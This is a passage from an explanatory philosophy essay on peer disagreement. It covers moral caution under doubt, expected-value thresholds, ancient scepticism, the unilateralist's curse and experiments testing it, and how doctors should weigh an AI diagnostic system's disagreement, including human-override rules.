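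Gausselin had already argued that an earlier version of this defence does not help Tom. When Tom doubts that Jimmy is his peer, he is doubting Jimmy's reliability, so he can't claim that his lowered confidence, even if irrational, is accurate. The defence is also easiest to accept when the rival theory has as little to do with truth as the senior students' theory does, but Connie's real opponents hold more sensible theories. On Kelly's view, a credence at the midpoint may be irrational because it neglects the original evidence, and learning that you have neglected evidence usually gives you a reason to change your mind. Connie could still answer that she doesn't know which way to change it, because she and her peer disagree about what the original evidence supports.

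## Whether doubt about a belief is a reason not to act

Connie can leave it open whether conciliationism is true, because little depends on her answer. People who lose confidence in a moral or practical belief often have to decide what to do anyway, and they may feel that the doubt is itself a reason to do nothing. The reasoning has four steps:

1. Your peers disagree, in roughly equal numbers, about whether an act is permissible.
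2. You should therefore suspend judgement on whether it is.
3. You therefore have no justified belief that it is permissible.
4. You should therefore not do it.

On the equal-weight view, the second step follows from the first, provided that the people who disagree are your peers, which is often disputed in ethics. The third step adds almost nothing to the second. But the first three steps are about belief and the fourth is about conduct, so the argument needs another premise to reach the fourth.

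Cosker-Rowland (2017), in *The epistemology of moral disagreement*, considers the principle that if you are not justified in believing an act is permissible, then it is not permissible for you. Penny, a police officer at a shooting range, has no good reason to rule out that a cleaner is moving about behind the targets. So she isn't justified in believing that she may shoot, and it seems impermissible for her to do so. By the same principle, if disagreement among peers removes a meat-eater's justification for believing that eating meat is permissible, then he may not eat it.

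The premise is too strong as it stands. Suppose a doctor's colleagues disagree about whether she may go on treating a dying patient, and also about whether she may stop. She isn't justified in believing that either course is permissible, so the premise forbids both, but she has to take one of them. Penny has an easier choice, because nobody thinks it wrong to leave a target alone.

### Matheson's principle of moral caution

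In *Moral Caution and the Epistemology of Disagreement*, Matheson (2016) defends a narrower premise, which applies only when you know that refraining from an act is not wrong. If you have considered whether the act is seriously wrong, and you should either believe that it is or suspend judgement, then you morally should not do it.

Matheson illustrates the principle in *Applying Moral Caution in the Face of Disagreement* (2021). Vlad is crushing old cars at a junkyard. As he loads the next one, his friend Lola screams that her daughter has climbed into it. Another friend, Marco, hasn't seen the girl but is quite sure she isn't there. Vlad should suspend judgement about whether she is in the car, and he knows there is nothing wrong with leaving it alone for now. Matheson thinks it would be wrong for Vlad to crush the car before looking, even if it is empty. But if another man, Uri, has a second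 remote control for the crusher and knows the car is empty, Uri may crush it.

The principle is less strict than some other rules about moral risk. One rule always requires the option most likely to be right, so it forbids an act with an 89 per cent chance of being permissible if an alternative has a 93 per cent chance. Matheson's principle allows the act, because 89 per cent is high enough that you should not suspend judgement. The principle also does not forbid every act you know little about, since he thinks you need some positive reason to suspect an act is wrong before you suspend judgement on it.

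A lone dissenting expert does not trigger the principle either. If 98 dentists in 100 recommend flossing, you may believe them. Under the principle, you should suspend judgement when expert opinion is in what Matheson calls "disarray", with no clearly dominant view. Cosker-Rowland suggests that a split among your peers between 40–60 and 60–40 is enough to require this.

Matheson applies the principle to meat, abortion and charitable giving. Experts disagree about whether eating meat is seriously wrong, but hardly any think it wrong to abstain, except where someone would starve. The principle therefore implies, without any premise about animal rights, that people should not eat meat in most circumstances. The case against abortion has the same form. Experts disagree about whether abortion is seriously wrong, but they seldom claim that a woman is obliged to have one. On the original principle,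 abortion would therefore be wrong in many circumstances, though not where the pregnancy endangers the woman's life, because experts disagree about whether she may refrain in that case. Neither argument supports a legal ban, since experts also disagree about whether a ban would be permissible.

With charity, caution is a reason to act. Philosophers disagree about whether it is seriously wrong for well-off people not to give more, but few think giving more would be wrong. Keeping the money is therefore the risky option, even though it is the default. Matheson's principle favours whichever option hardly any competent person objects to, and that option can require a large change in how you live.

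Peter Singer argues that you should give until giving more would hurt you as much as it helped others. Matheson would let you stop sooner, once experts begin to dispute whether giving more would be wrong, but he thinks most people would have to give a great deal before then. Cosker-Rowland finds that the simpler premise has a more extreme result. If your peers include act-consequentialists, who think you must always do whatever has the best results, you may have to give away almost everything you earn. To avoid this, Cosker-Rowland suggests exempting cases where complying would require extreme sacrifice.

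Caution can favour moral reform in the same way. Suppose the experts of some earlier period disagreed about slavery, but hardly any of them thought it wrong to free a slave. Under the principle, slaveholders should have freed the people they held. But caution can also obstruct reform. Matheson imagines a man who wants to enter an interracial marriage in a society whose moral experts are divided about whether such marriages are seriously wrong. Nobody objects to his staying single, so under the principle he should not marry. He would be exempt if he had good reason to attribute the experts' objections to prejudice, but not if he was justified in regarding them as the best judges.

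Matheson suggests that a defender of the principle could reply in two ways. The defender can accept the result and blame the society's poor moral thinking, which has made a permissible marriage wrong for this man. Or the defender can weaken the principle so that it applies only when refraining would not require a morally significant sacrifice from the person. Giving up a meaningful relationship is such a sacrifice, so the weaker principle leaves the man free to marry. Matheson thinks it would still rule out most meat-eating and require substantial giving. It would provide a much weaker case against abortion, because carrying a pregnancy to term is plausibly a significant burden.

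### What caution leaves out

The principle gives no guidance when refraining may also be wrong. For example, a legislator deciding whether to ban meat risks interfering with people's liberty for no good reason if she bans it, and allowing a serious wrong if she doesn't. Matheson counts this lack of guidance as an advantage over the precautionary principle in public policy, which critics say paralyses people when every option carries a risk. But his principle avoids the paralysis by leaving people in that position without advice. Many decisions that divide doctors and governments are of this kind.

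The principle can also give one competent person something close to a veto. An airline refunds the fare for Trina's work trip because the flight was bad, and she wonders whether she may still claim the fare from her employer. She and her friend Lesley agree about all the facts but disagree about whether claiming it would be wrong. Matheson supposes that Trina should suspend judgement, and concludes that she should not claim the fare. A disagreement between two people is enough here, even if no profession is in disarray. If Lesley thinks claiming the fare is wrong, her opinion can stop Trina, whereas a friend who thought it merely permissible could not have made Trina go ahead. Lesley would lose this power if another friend persuaded Trina that failing to claim might be wrong too, since the principle would then no longer apply.

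The principle also applies regardless of how much good you forgo. Imagine a researcher who could test a vaccine by deliberately infecting willing volunteers. Suppose experts are evenly divided on whether this is seriously wrong, but all agree she has no duty to run the trial. Under the original principle she should not run it, whether having the vaccine sooner would save ten lives or ten thousand. The weakened principle might exempt her, depending on how one reads it. Matheson's wording mentions only costs "to the agent", which would exclude strangers' lives, but he also explains the principle as not requiring anyone to sacrifice something of significant moral value, which could include them.

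Weatherson (2014), in *Running Risks Morally*, rejects the principle's basic idea because he doesn't think taking a moral risk is wrong in itself. He compares two women. Carla is baking a cake for a fundraiser and reaches for an unmarked bottle that almost certainly contains sweetener but might contain arsenic. Martha has studied the arguments about eating meat and concluded that it is permissible, but she still has some doubt when she orders a steak. Weatherson thinks Carla acts wrongly if she uses the bottle, even if it holds sweetener, but Martha does nothing wrong if eating meat is in fact permissible. Carla is endangering people who certainly matter, while Martha knows what happens to the cow and is unsure only about how much the cow matters.

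One of Weatherson's reasons concerns motives. A good person rescues a drowning child because she cares about the child, not because she wants to have done the right thing. Someone who thinks eating meat is almost certainly permissible, and avoids it only in case it is wrong, seems to care more about her own moral record than about cows. The philosopher Michael Smith called this motive moral fetishism. Matheson replies that if taking a serious moral risk is wrong, then a person who avoids the risk is responding to what makes the act wrong. This answers the charge only for someone who already accepts that such risks are wrong, which Weatherson denies.

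Weatherson also argues that the simplest rule of caution makes moral uncertainty incoherent. Suppose Martha is certain that it is wrong to choose an option that might be wrong when another is definitely permissible. If she is only 95 per cent sure that eating steak is permissible, she can deduce that it is wrong, so she shouldn't have been 95 per cent sure. Matheson can avoid the contradiction by saying that Martha may be unsure whether eating meat wrongs the animal but sure that it would be wrong for her to take the chance.

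Martha, as Weatherson describes her, is too confident for his principle to apply. It would apply if she learned that the experts were evenly divided and lowered her credence to a half. For anyone who accepts both moral caution and the equal-weight view, learning about a disagreement can therefore make it wrong to eat a meal that was permissible the day before.

### How confident you need to be

The cases of Penny, Vlad and Carla make caution look compelling, but all three stand to gain almost nothing and might kill someone. You can explain why they should hold back by comparing the possible gain and loss, without a special principle about doubt. Suppose an act gains *G* if it is right and loses *L* if it is wrong, compared with leaving things as they are. If your credence that it is right is *p*, its expected value is

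*pG* − (1 − *p*)*L*.

This is more than zero, and the act is worth doing, when *p* is greater than

*L* / (*G* + *L*).

The table shows what happens when the possible gain is 10 and a peer's dissent lowers your credence from 0.9 to 0.5.

| Loss if wrong | Credence needed | Expected value at 0.9 | Expected value at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.29 | 8.6 | 3 |
| 20 | 0.67 | 7 | −5 |

The disagreement makes the act less attractive when the loss would be 4, but the act is still worth doing, whereas it is no longer worth doing when the loss would be 20. The disagreement lowers credence by the same amount in both rows, but it changes the decision only where credence falls below the threshold for acting. Doubt is therefore a reason against acting in the sense that it always lowers the expected value, but it is often not a sufficient reason.

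The calculation also applies when refraining may be wrong. Because *G* and *L* measure the difference between acting and not acting, *G* includes the harm that continues if you do nothing. A doctor who is unsure about an operation can include in *G* the pain her patient would suffer without it. A researcher with ten thousand lives at stake has a much larger *G* than one with ten, so needs less confidence to go ahead.

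Maximising expected value is sometimes more demanding than moral caution. If a steak gives you a pleasure worth 1, and eating it is a net loss of 20 if eating meat is wrong, you need a credence above 0.95 that eating meat is permissible to justify eating the steak. At 0.9, the expected value is −1.1, so you should leave it. Under Matheson's principle you could eat it at 0.9, since you should no longer be suspending judgement. Each approach therefore sometimes permits what the other rules out, and comparing stakes doesn't always make it easier to do what you already wanted.

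The numbers are hard to find. A doctor can compare months of pain with a known risk of death, but it is less clear how to compare the wrong of killing a cow, if it is a wrong, with the pleasure of a meal. People who disagree about the morality of meat will usually disagree about this too. Some also think that certain acts, such as killing an innocent person, are wrong however much good they would do, so they will not accept any finite figure for *L*. Matheson's principle needs only a judgement that an act may be seriously wrong and that the alternative isn't, which is easier to make. That seems a good reason to use it as a rule of thumb, but only when little would be lost by following it.

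The calculation also assumes that your decision settles whether the act happens. If several people could each do it independently, the most confident of them may go ahead even when the others hold back, and the calculation has to allow for that.

### Doubt as a reason to inquire

Someone who suspends judgement can also try to find out more before deciding. Küspert (2023), in *Conciliating to avoid moral scepticism*, argues that taking disagreement seriously is the way to avoid moral scepticism. If a capable person's dissent should weaken your moral belief, her agreement should strengthen it, because your trust in her shouldn't depend on whether she agrees with you. People who dismiss dissent can't consistently count agreement as support, and Küspert thinks they need that support because moral inquiry is collective and nobody is entitled to much confidence alone.

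An abstract for *Conciliating to Avoid Moral Scepticism* adds that you should suspend judgement only for the time being. Unlike a moral sceptic, who suspends judgement as a final position, a conciliationist can end the suspension if more people come to agree. On this account, disagreement gives you a reason to keep investigating, and the four-step argument is wrong to treat suspension as final.

The figures in the table show how much an investigation could be worth. If you could learn for certain whether the act was right before deciding, you would act only if it was. At a credence of 0.5, you would have a 0.5 chance of gaining 10 and would otherwise get nothing, so the expected value would be 5. When the possible loss is 4, acting immediately is worth 3, so learning the answer first is worth another 2. Before your peer disagreed, when your credence was 0.9, it would have been worth only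 0.4. When the possible loss is 20, the disagreement raises the value of learning the answer from 2 to 5. The disagreement strengthens your reason to investigate in both cases, but it gives you sufficient reason not to act if you can't investigate only when the possible loss is 20.

Vlad can look inside the car in a few seconds, and two diners can use a calculator, but moral disagreements are harder to resolve. Matheson points out that nobody has a "moral calculator", and that philosophers tend to add new positions over time without giving up the old ones. Someone who wants to wait for them to agree about meat will still have to choose what to eat thousands of times in the meantime. Küspert's account explains why suspending judgement need not be permanent, but not how to act while judgement is suspended.

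Jane Friedman connects suspension with inquiry even more closely. She holds that anyone who suspends judgement on a question is inquiring into it, according to Flamini (2024) in *An Account of Suspended Judgment as Suspended Acceptance*, though many philosophers have criticised or modified this view. If she is right, a person who uses disagreement as an excuse to stop thinking has not suspended judgement. But you can have a credence of 0.5 in something without any interest in investigating it, and that credence is enough to calculate whether to act.

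### Whether a sceptic can act

Critics of the ancient sceptics argued that someone who withheld assent from everything would be unable to act at all. The argument relied on the Stoic view that a person acts only by assenting to an impression, for example by accepting that the thing in front of her is food and that she should eat it. Diogenes Laertius, the biographer of the Greek philosophers, repeats a story that the sceptic Pyrrho's friends had to follow him about to keep him away from cliffs, carts and dogs. He also reports that a later sceptic denied that Pyrrho was so careless, and says that Pyrrho lived to be nearly ninety.

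Sextus Empiricus, whose *Outlines of Pyrrhonism* is the fullest surviving account of the school, answers that sceptics can follow appearances without believing that things are as they appear. He lists four guides to everyday life: the natural ability to perceive and think, hunger and thirst, laws and customs, and training in a trade. A Pyrrhonist doctor can therefore treat a fever as other doctors do, without any opinion about the hidden nature of the disease.

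Sextus's critics said this would fail when a sceptic faced a serious moral choice. If a tyrant ordered him to do something unspeakable, he would have to obey or refuse, and either way he would show that he thought one course better. Sextus replied that the sceptic would follow the laws and customs he had grown up with. This shows that the sceptic could choose, but gives him little reason to hope he would choose well. In a society that approved of slavery, a sceptic who followed custom would not oppose it.

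The sceptics of Plato's Academy had a more flexible answer. Carneades, who led the Academy in the second century BC, held that a person could act on a persuasive impression without accepting it as true. Sextus reports his example of a man who sees a coil of rope in a dark room and takes it for a snake. The man jumps over it, turns back, notices that it doesn't move, and prods it with a stick before he decides it is safe. According to Carneades, people act on how things seem and check more thoroughly when more depends on it, which resembles the modern calculation.

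A modern conciliationist needs much less than a complete sceptic to explain how she can act, because she suspends judgement only where her peers disagree. She can still believe that the car in front of her may contain a child and that children matter. In *Conciliationism and the Menace of Scepticism*, Machuca (2015) considers the more serious charge that conciliationism leads to widespread scepticism and so threatens our intellectual and social lives. He answers that critics tend to assume such scepticism is untenable when they ought to show that it is.

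In *Conciliationism and Fictionalism*, Hunt suggests that you can stay committed to a disputed philosophical view after you stop believing it by treating it as a fiction, much as a reader follows a novel without thinking that its events happened. That may be enough for someone who wants to keep developing and defending a theory in a seminar. It would not be enough for the researcher deciding whether to infect her volunteers, because she needs some indication of how likely she is to do something seriously wrong, which a credence gives her and a fiction does not.

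## Deferring when any one agent can act alone

Suppose that twenty teams could each run the vaccine trial. All of them want to save lives, and nineteen conclude that the trial would do more harm than good. The twentieth, which has the highest opinion of the trial, can still go ahead.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. It arises when several agents share a goal, any of them can take a step without the others' consent, and each relies on her own estimate of how much good the step would do. Since one agent is enough to take the step, whoever rates it most highly decides for everyone, and the group takes such steps too often. This can happen even if nobody is selfish or biased towards action.

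In 1859 Australia had almost no wild rabbits, though many people could have introduced them. Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, imported a dozen or two for hunting, and their descendants destroyed large areas of the country. Another of the article's examples is harder to judge. In the late 1970s probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and all four kept it secret. The staff of the magazine *The Progressive* thought this secrecy was fuelling the Cold War, so they pieced together the mechanism and published it.

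### How often someone gets it wrong

In the model that Bostrom and his co-authors use, each agent's estimate is the true value of the step plus a random error. Suppose the true value is −1, so the step would do harm, and the errors follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. An agent acts wrongly if her error is greater than 1, which has a probability *p* of about 0.16. If *N* agents err independently, the probability that at least one of them acts wrongly is

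1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

If the agents' errors are independent, the chance that at least one goes wrong is about 58 per cent for five agents, 82 per cent for ten and 97 per cent for twenty, although each is as good a judge as the lone agent who goes wrong 16 per cent of the time.

Economists had already described a similar problem in auctions, the winner's curse. The bidder who most overestimates an item tends to win it and so to pay too much. A large group helps when you average its members' estimates, as with the sweets in the jar, but here only the highest estimate counts. With five agents, the highest is on average 1.16 above the true value, and with twenty, 1.87. The problem is smaller when agents make the same mistakes. If all five relied on one misleading report and made exactly the same error, they would act wrongly no more often than a single agent.

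### Acting alone and blocking alone

The problem is reversed when a step needs everyone's consent, because any one agent can then block it. In a Norse myth that Bostrom and colleagues retell, the goddess of the underworld agrees to release the god Baldr if everything in the world weeps for him, but one giantess refuses, so he has to stay. Each of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council can veto a resolution, and some vetoes may reflect honest disagreement about the common good. *The heckler's veto is also subject to the unilateralist's curse* (Davis, 2020) makes the same point about people who can stop others from speaking.

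Suppose a step has a true value of +1 and any one of five agents can block it. Each has a 16 per cent chance of wrongly thinking it harmful, so at least one blocks it about 58 per cent of the time. The table shows what happens to a harmful step (−1) and a good one (+1) when the group requires different numbers of votes in favour.

| Votes needed out of five | Harmful step goes ahead | Good step fails |
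|---|---|---|
| 1 (anyone can act) | 58% | 0.01% |
| 2 | 18% | 0.3% |
| 3 (majority) | 3% | 3% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 18% |
| 5 (anyone can block) | 0.01% | 58% |

Under majority rule, a good step goes ahead about 97 per cent of the time. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, an essay about campaign groups, places unilateral action and required consensus at opposite ends of a spectrum. A group can therefore avoid the strict form of the curse but still suffer a milder one, for example if any two members can act without the rest.

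Each agent in the table goes entirely by her own estimate, so none of them is modest. Good steps fail so often in the bottom row because of the voting rule. If the five shared their estimates and all adopted the average, they would agree about what to do, and the number of votes required would no longer matter. A harmful step would go ahead only about 1 per cent of the time, and a good step would fail just as rarely. Giving one another's estimates equal weight would therefore make a group in which anyone can block much more likely to act. Matheson's principle of moral caution can also lead to inaction, but it does so by treating serious doubt about a step as a reason against taking it.

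A simple majority is not always the best rule either. Suppose a step is equally likely to be harmful or good, but wrongly taking it causes a hundred times as much loss as wrongly rejecting it. Requiring four of the five votes then produces the smallest expected loss. Requiring all five is slightly worse, because the group loses more by blocking additional good steps than it saves by preventing the few remaining harmful ones.

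### The principle of conformity

The article's remedy is a principle of conformity. If you are acting for the common good and could take or block a step on your own, you should make yourself less likely to do so, enough to remove the group's bias. The principle applies equally to someone about to block what everyone else wants, although its name suggests going along with everyone else. It doesn't specify how to comply, but the article offers three methods.

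The obvious response is to discuss the step first, sharing evidence and reasoning. But the people who could act may not know of one another, and well-informed people often still disagree after a long discussion. Discussion itself can also be dangerous. In the article's example, scientists have accidentally made a form of HIV that spreads through the air and must decide whether to publish. If they consulted every laboratory that might make the same discovery, they would almost certainly reveal it.

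You can also adjust your own estimate without talking to anyone. If five people could take a step, your decision to take it makes a difference only if the other four decide against it. So you should ask how good the step would seem if you knew that four equally competent people had declined. This is close to Elga's rule, except that you imagine the disagreement instead of being told about it.

Bostrom and colleagues calculate how cautious this should make you if the true values of such steps are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. A lone agent should act whenever her estimate is above zero. If two agents could act, each should act only if her estimate is above 0.54, and if four could, only if it is above 1. By itself, an estimate of 0.54 implies an expected true value of 0.27, because half of the variation in such estimates is error. But if the second of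 two agents has declined to act, his estimate was below 0.54, which lowers the expected value to zero.

This caution need not block many good steps. If five agents act only on estimates above 1, the harmful step in the table goes ahead about 11 per cent of the time instead of 58, while the good step still goes ahead 97 per cent of the time. This is because at least one of the five agents is quite likely to overestimate a good step enough to clear the higher bar.

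*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, an essay that applies work on juries by Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, argues that people often overlook how much the curse depends on naive agents. Suppose five scientists each have either a favourable or an unfavourable impression of publishing a paper, and each impression is right 75 per cent of the time. If they all act on their impressions, a harmful paper will be published 76 per cent of the time. But a rational altruist with a favourable impression should reason that her choice matters only if the other four have unfavourable ones. In that case, the chance that publishing is good is less than 4 per cent, so she should not publish.

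But the others can reason in the same way. If they would all keep quiet whatever their impressions, their silence is no evidence against the paper, so she should trust her own impression and publish. To escape this circle, each scientist with a favourable impression should publish only some of the time, in this case about 43 per cent. A harmful paper then appears about 43 per cent of the time, and a good one stays unpublished about 14 per cent of the time. A majority vote would be wrong only about 10 per cent of the time for either kind of paper, so rational agents who can't communicate still do much worse than a group that votes.

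Few people could work out such probabilities, and they would also need to know how many others were able to act. Bostrom and colleagues concede that the method may usually be impractical. But *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* suggests applying a rough version of it to timing. If you are about to take a step years before anyone else with the same goals would, that is some evidence that the step is too early.

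The article's remaining method, summed up as "comply in action, defy in thought", is to leave the decision to a group procedure whatever you believe about the step. Even an arbitrary procedure helps. If only the tallest of the five agents may decide, a harmful step goes ahead 16 per cent of the time, because the group then errs no more often than one person would. A majority vote does much better and is easier to defend to the agents whom the height rule would exclude. If the agents can't hold a vote, each can adopt the rule of acting only if she expects most of those able to take the step to favour it.

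Scientists have used procedures of this kind. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists decided to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety together. The pause lasted until the Asilomar Conference in February 1975, where they agreed on guidelines for resuming the work.

Deciding who should have a vote is harder. If three people could each take a step that would affect millions, two of them may favour it even though most of the millions do not. A vote among those able to act may also leave out people who thought the step so unwise that they never acquired the means to take it. And if one of five countries intends to go ahead whatever the result, the other four may reasonably refuse to let it vote. Bostrom and colleagues leave these questions open. Someone who defers to the balance of opinion, as strong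 modesty requires, has a similar difficulty in choosing whose opinions to count.

### When people are already too cautious

The principle of conformity helps only if the group would otherwise act too often. Bostrom and colleagues concede that it is "not at all clear" that people would have done better to follow it in the past, because dissidents often started what we now regard as progress. If people have a strong bias towards the status quo, the unilateralist's curse may partly offset it, and removing only the curse could make things worse.

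This could happen in the model. Suppose five agents are so afraid of criticism that they act only on estimates above 1. Without knowing it, they are already about as cautious as they should be. If they then read about the curse and raise their threshold by another 1, a good step that used to go ahead 97 per cent of the time will go ahead only 58 per cent of the time.

In an earlier draft, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013), Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas discuss this concession at greater length. They call it "embarrassing" that the principle seems to require Galileo to obey the Church, and offer two explanations of why unilateral action may have done more good than harm. One is that people have been too deferential for other reasons. The other is luck, since many separate decisions to pursue science may amount to one large gamble that happened to succeed. If the explanation is luck, we should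 adopt the principle now, but if people were too deferential, we should first ask whether they still are. The published article suggests that scientists may no longer be too deferential, because they now win prizes for being original and for being first.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* answers that the pressures against acting alone are as strong as ever, including conformity, loyalty to friends, lawsuits, lost funding and the difficulty of finding a better way to do anything. Its examples of people who did good by acting alone include Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Nazis, Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery, and Ignaz Semmelweis, who made doctors wash their hands. The essay concludes that people who want to stop a particular step should argue about the specific harm it would do.

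Schindler and Tubman are weak counterexamples, because the people who would have stopped them did not share their goals. A reader who replied to the essay makes the same point about Galileo and Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. If Ellsberg had imagined a vote among the officials who could have leaked the papers, he would have stayed silent, but many of those officials had taken part in what the papers revealed. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that including outsiders in the vote might change the result. But you have to decide for yourself whether your opponents share your goals, and anyone eager to act can easily persuade himself that they don't.

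Semmelweis is a better example, since other doctors presumably wanted their patients to live. But a doctor can try handwashing on one ward, count the deaths and stop if it does no good, whereas Austin could not get back the rabbits he had released. Acting alone is most useful when other people can observe the result and reverse it, so the historical record may be a poor guide to steps that nobody can undo.

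Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks that existing institutions often deal with the problem. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should almost certainly pass it on, because later testing exists to catch them. An entrepreneur may be wise to expect failure, but society still benefits when many entrepreneurs try ideas that most people think worthless. A single city could probably afford to cool the planet by releasing sulphates into the upper atmosphere, but Armstrong expects countries to settle such matters by slow negotiation, as they do with pollution.

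He thinks individuals need to worry about the curse mainly where such safeguards are missing, which can happen with small risks of extreme disaster, poorly regulated activities and new technologies. One of his examples is experiments that make flu viruses more dangerous, where researchers relied on safety reviews designed for ordinary research. Another is the lead that manufacturers added to petrol in the 1920s, when governments had little ability to control pollution. The petrol example fits less well, since it shows the harm one product can do without regulation rather than the effect of many people judging it separately. His general advice is still sensible, because you lose little by acting on an optimistic estimate if a later check will catch your mistake.

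### How people behave when one is enough

Lewis, Allen and colleagues (2024), in *It Only Takes One*, tested whether people allow for the curse. (The first author is Joshua Lewis, not Gregory Lewis, who defends strong modesty.) They ran eight experiments with 1,518 participants and three supplementary studies with another 847. Some experiments presented scenarios to elected policymakers, doctors, lawyers and judges, and AI researchers. In others, members of the public played economic games. Everyone who could impose an event shared a goal but had different information about whether the event would further it.

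The researchers found that people often imposed an event when their own information made it look only slightly better than the alternative, even though others might know more. But people also disliked being solely responsible for a bad outcome, and sometimes declined to impose an event that looked desirable. The first tendency was usually stronger, so people imposed events too often. The fear of sole responsibility reduced this excess only when few people could impose an event and they knew that the stakes were high.

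*Unilateralist*, Baldava's 2025 computer simulation, describes the game in the fifth experiment. One of two boxes holds a reward. If any member of the group chooses box B, the group must open it. Otherwise, it opens box A. Each member receives a private signal that points to one of the boxes and has a known chance of being right, between 51 and 100 per cent. She must decide how reliable a signal for B has to be before she acts on it.

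In Baldava's approximation of the results, people in groups of three required a signal about 76 per cent reliable, almost exactly the best threshold for a group of that size. When the reward was a dollar instead of a cent, they required about 80 per cent, which is a little too cautious. In a group of 50, the best threshold is about 97 per cent, but people's threshold would rise only to about 77 per cent. If all 50 members used the lower threshold, they would wrongly open box B more than 90 per cent of the time when the reward was in box A, compared with about 6 per cent at the best threshold. Baldava fitted the simulation to the original experiment, so it is not an independent test, but it shows why people can behave sensibly in a small group and badly in a large one.

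An older experiment suggests that people can make this mistake in either direction. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) reports results from Charles Holt and Roger Sherman, who asked people to bid for an item whose seller knew more about its value than they did. A rational bidder considers what the seller's acceptance would reveal about the item's value. In a version where ignoring this leads people to bid too much, the average bid was 3.78, while the best bid was about 3. In a version where ignoring it leads them to bid too little, the average was 0.74, while the best bid was about 1. In a third version, where ignoring it made no difference, the average was 2.03, very close to the best bid of 2. People who neglect what others' choices reveal may therefore be too quick to act when any one person can act alone, and too quick to block action when any one person can block it.

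These games leave out the lawsuits and lost careers that can deter people from acting alone, so they can't show that people outside the laboratory do so too often. Other evidence is more encouraging about people's reasoning. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* cites a 2000 study in which individual jurors took some account of when their votes would be decisive, and a 2003 study in which firms bidding in federal auctions largely avoided the winner's curse. But a firm that bids regularly can learn from the times it paid too much, while a scientist with a dangerous discovery may have to decide only once whether to publish.

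## When an AI system disagrees with a human expert

A hospital can test an AI system on thousands of old scans whose correct diagnoses it knows, so it may have a better record of the system's mistakes than of its doctors'. Suppose a physician judges a new scan to be normal and the system reports an abnormality. On the equal-weight view, how far she should revise her judgement towards the system's depends on how likely each of them is to be right when they disagree. Some philosophers doubt that she can compare herself with a machine in this way.

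### Whether a machine can be a peer

Kelly's definition of a peer requires peers to be equal in virtues such as intelligence and thoughtfulness, and it is unclear what would make a scan-reading program as thoughtful as a radiologist. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, warn that applying such terms to AI systems risks misclassifying them. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) goes further, arguing that systems that generate text choose likely continuations and have no internal place to test, withdraw or defend a claim. It considers this a problem even when the answers are accurate.

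On Elga's much less demanding definition, a system is your peer if you expect it to be right as often as you are when the two of you disagree, however it works internally. The thermometers and watches used in arguments for equal weight have no intellectual virtues either. On this definition, such virtues matter only as evidence of reliability, and a long track record on cases like the one in dispute is better evidence.

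Philosophers still disagree about whether to describe an AI system as an expert who gives testimony or as an instrument. Most accounts of testimony require a speaker who intends to communicate something, and AI systems probably have no intentions. In *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, Bell (2026) proposes keeping the existing concepts and reasoning about AI systems as if they were human testifiers, much as physicists reason about gas molecules as if they were billiard balls. In *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, Majszak and Sartori (2026) argue that a system can be both a "scientific instrument" and an "expert". The doctor can use either description, provided she knows how often the system is right.

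### What a track record can hide

An AI system's overall record may be a poor guide to an unusual case. Suppose a system is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, but 100 of the 1,000 are unlike the cases its developers trained it on. It gets 846 of the 900 familiar cases right (94 per cent) but only 54 of the 100 unfamiliar ones (54 per cent). Suppose also that a doctor is right 85 per cent of the time on both kinds of case, and that her errors are independent of the system's. When they disagree, she will be right about 27 per cent of the time in familiar cases and 83 per cent of the time in unfamiliar ones, so she should give the system's disagreement much more weight in familiar cases.

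It is harder for the doctor to tell which kind of case she has when she can't see the system's reasoning. At the restaurant, you can ask your friend how she got $45. Elga's rule requires you to set aside the detailed steps of your own reasoning, so the doctor can apply it even to a system that gives no reasons. But she would still want to know whether the system had reacted to a tumour or to a mark left by the scanner. Some tools estimate which features of an image most influenced the output. Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, think these help only to a degree, because the doctor has to interpret the features using her own assumptions. A chatbot will give reasons if she asks, but they may not be what produced its answer.

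The record also doesn't show which mistakes the system shares with other judges. Thomas Grote and Philipp Berens, whose work Pozzi and colleagues discuss, suggest that deferring to a system can be reasonable because its developers have probably trained it on the opinions of several expert clinicians. That training is also a reason to expect the system to repeat those clinicians' mistakes. If three systems learned from the same labelled scans, their agreement may provide little more evidence than one system's verdict.

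### Three rules for medicine

One rule is to defer to the system if it is more accurate. Jens Christian Bjerring and Jacob Busch argued in 2021 that a doctor who meets her epistemic obligations will adopt the superior system's verdict. They also thought that doing so would violate central principles of patient-centred medicine.

Official guidance usually leaves the final decision to the human. Under Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, the people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output. The World Health Organization and the American Medical Association recommend something similar. Pozzi and colleagues object that such guidance rarely specifies when a doctor should use this power, so she may overrule a reliable system merely because she dislikes algorithms. They illustrate the danger with the 2015 rollercoaster crash at Alton Towers, which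 seriously injured five people after staff overrode a computerised safety system. They acknowledge that comparable medical cases are poorly documented.

Kempt and Nagel propose a third rule, the rule of disagreement. If an autonomous system contradicts the physician's initial diagnosis, the case counts as a "disagreement requiring a second opinion of another physician". If the system agrees with her, she can go ahead. They compare this with breast-cancer screening in Germany, where a second expert automatically checks the first one's reading. The physician has to make her own diagnosis before she sees the system's, or she could adjust hers to match. In *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions* (2021), a summary of their proposal, they suggest designing systems that respond only to a diagnosis she has already made. They would not apply the rule where no doctor is available,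 since a machine's diagnosis may then be better than none.

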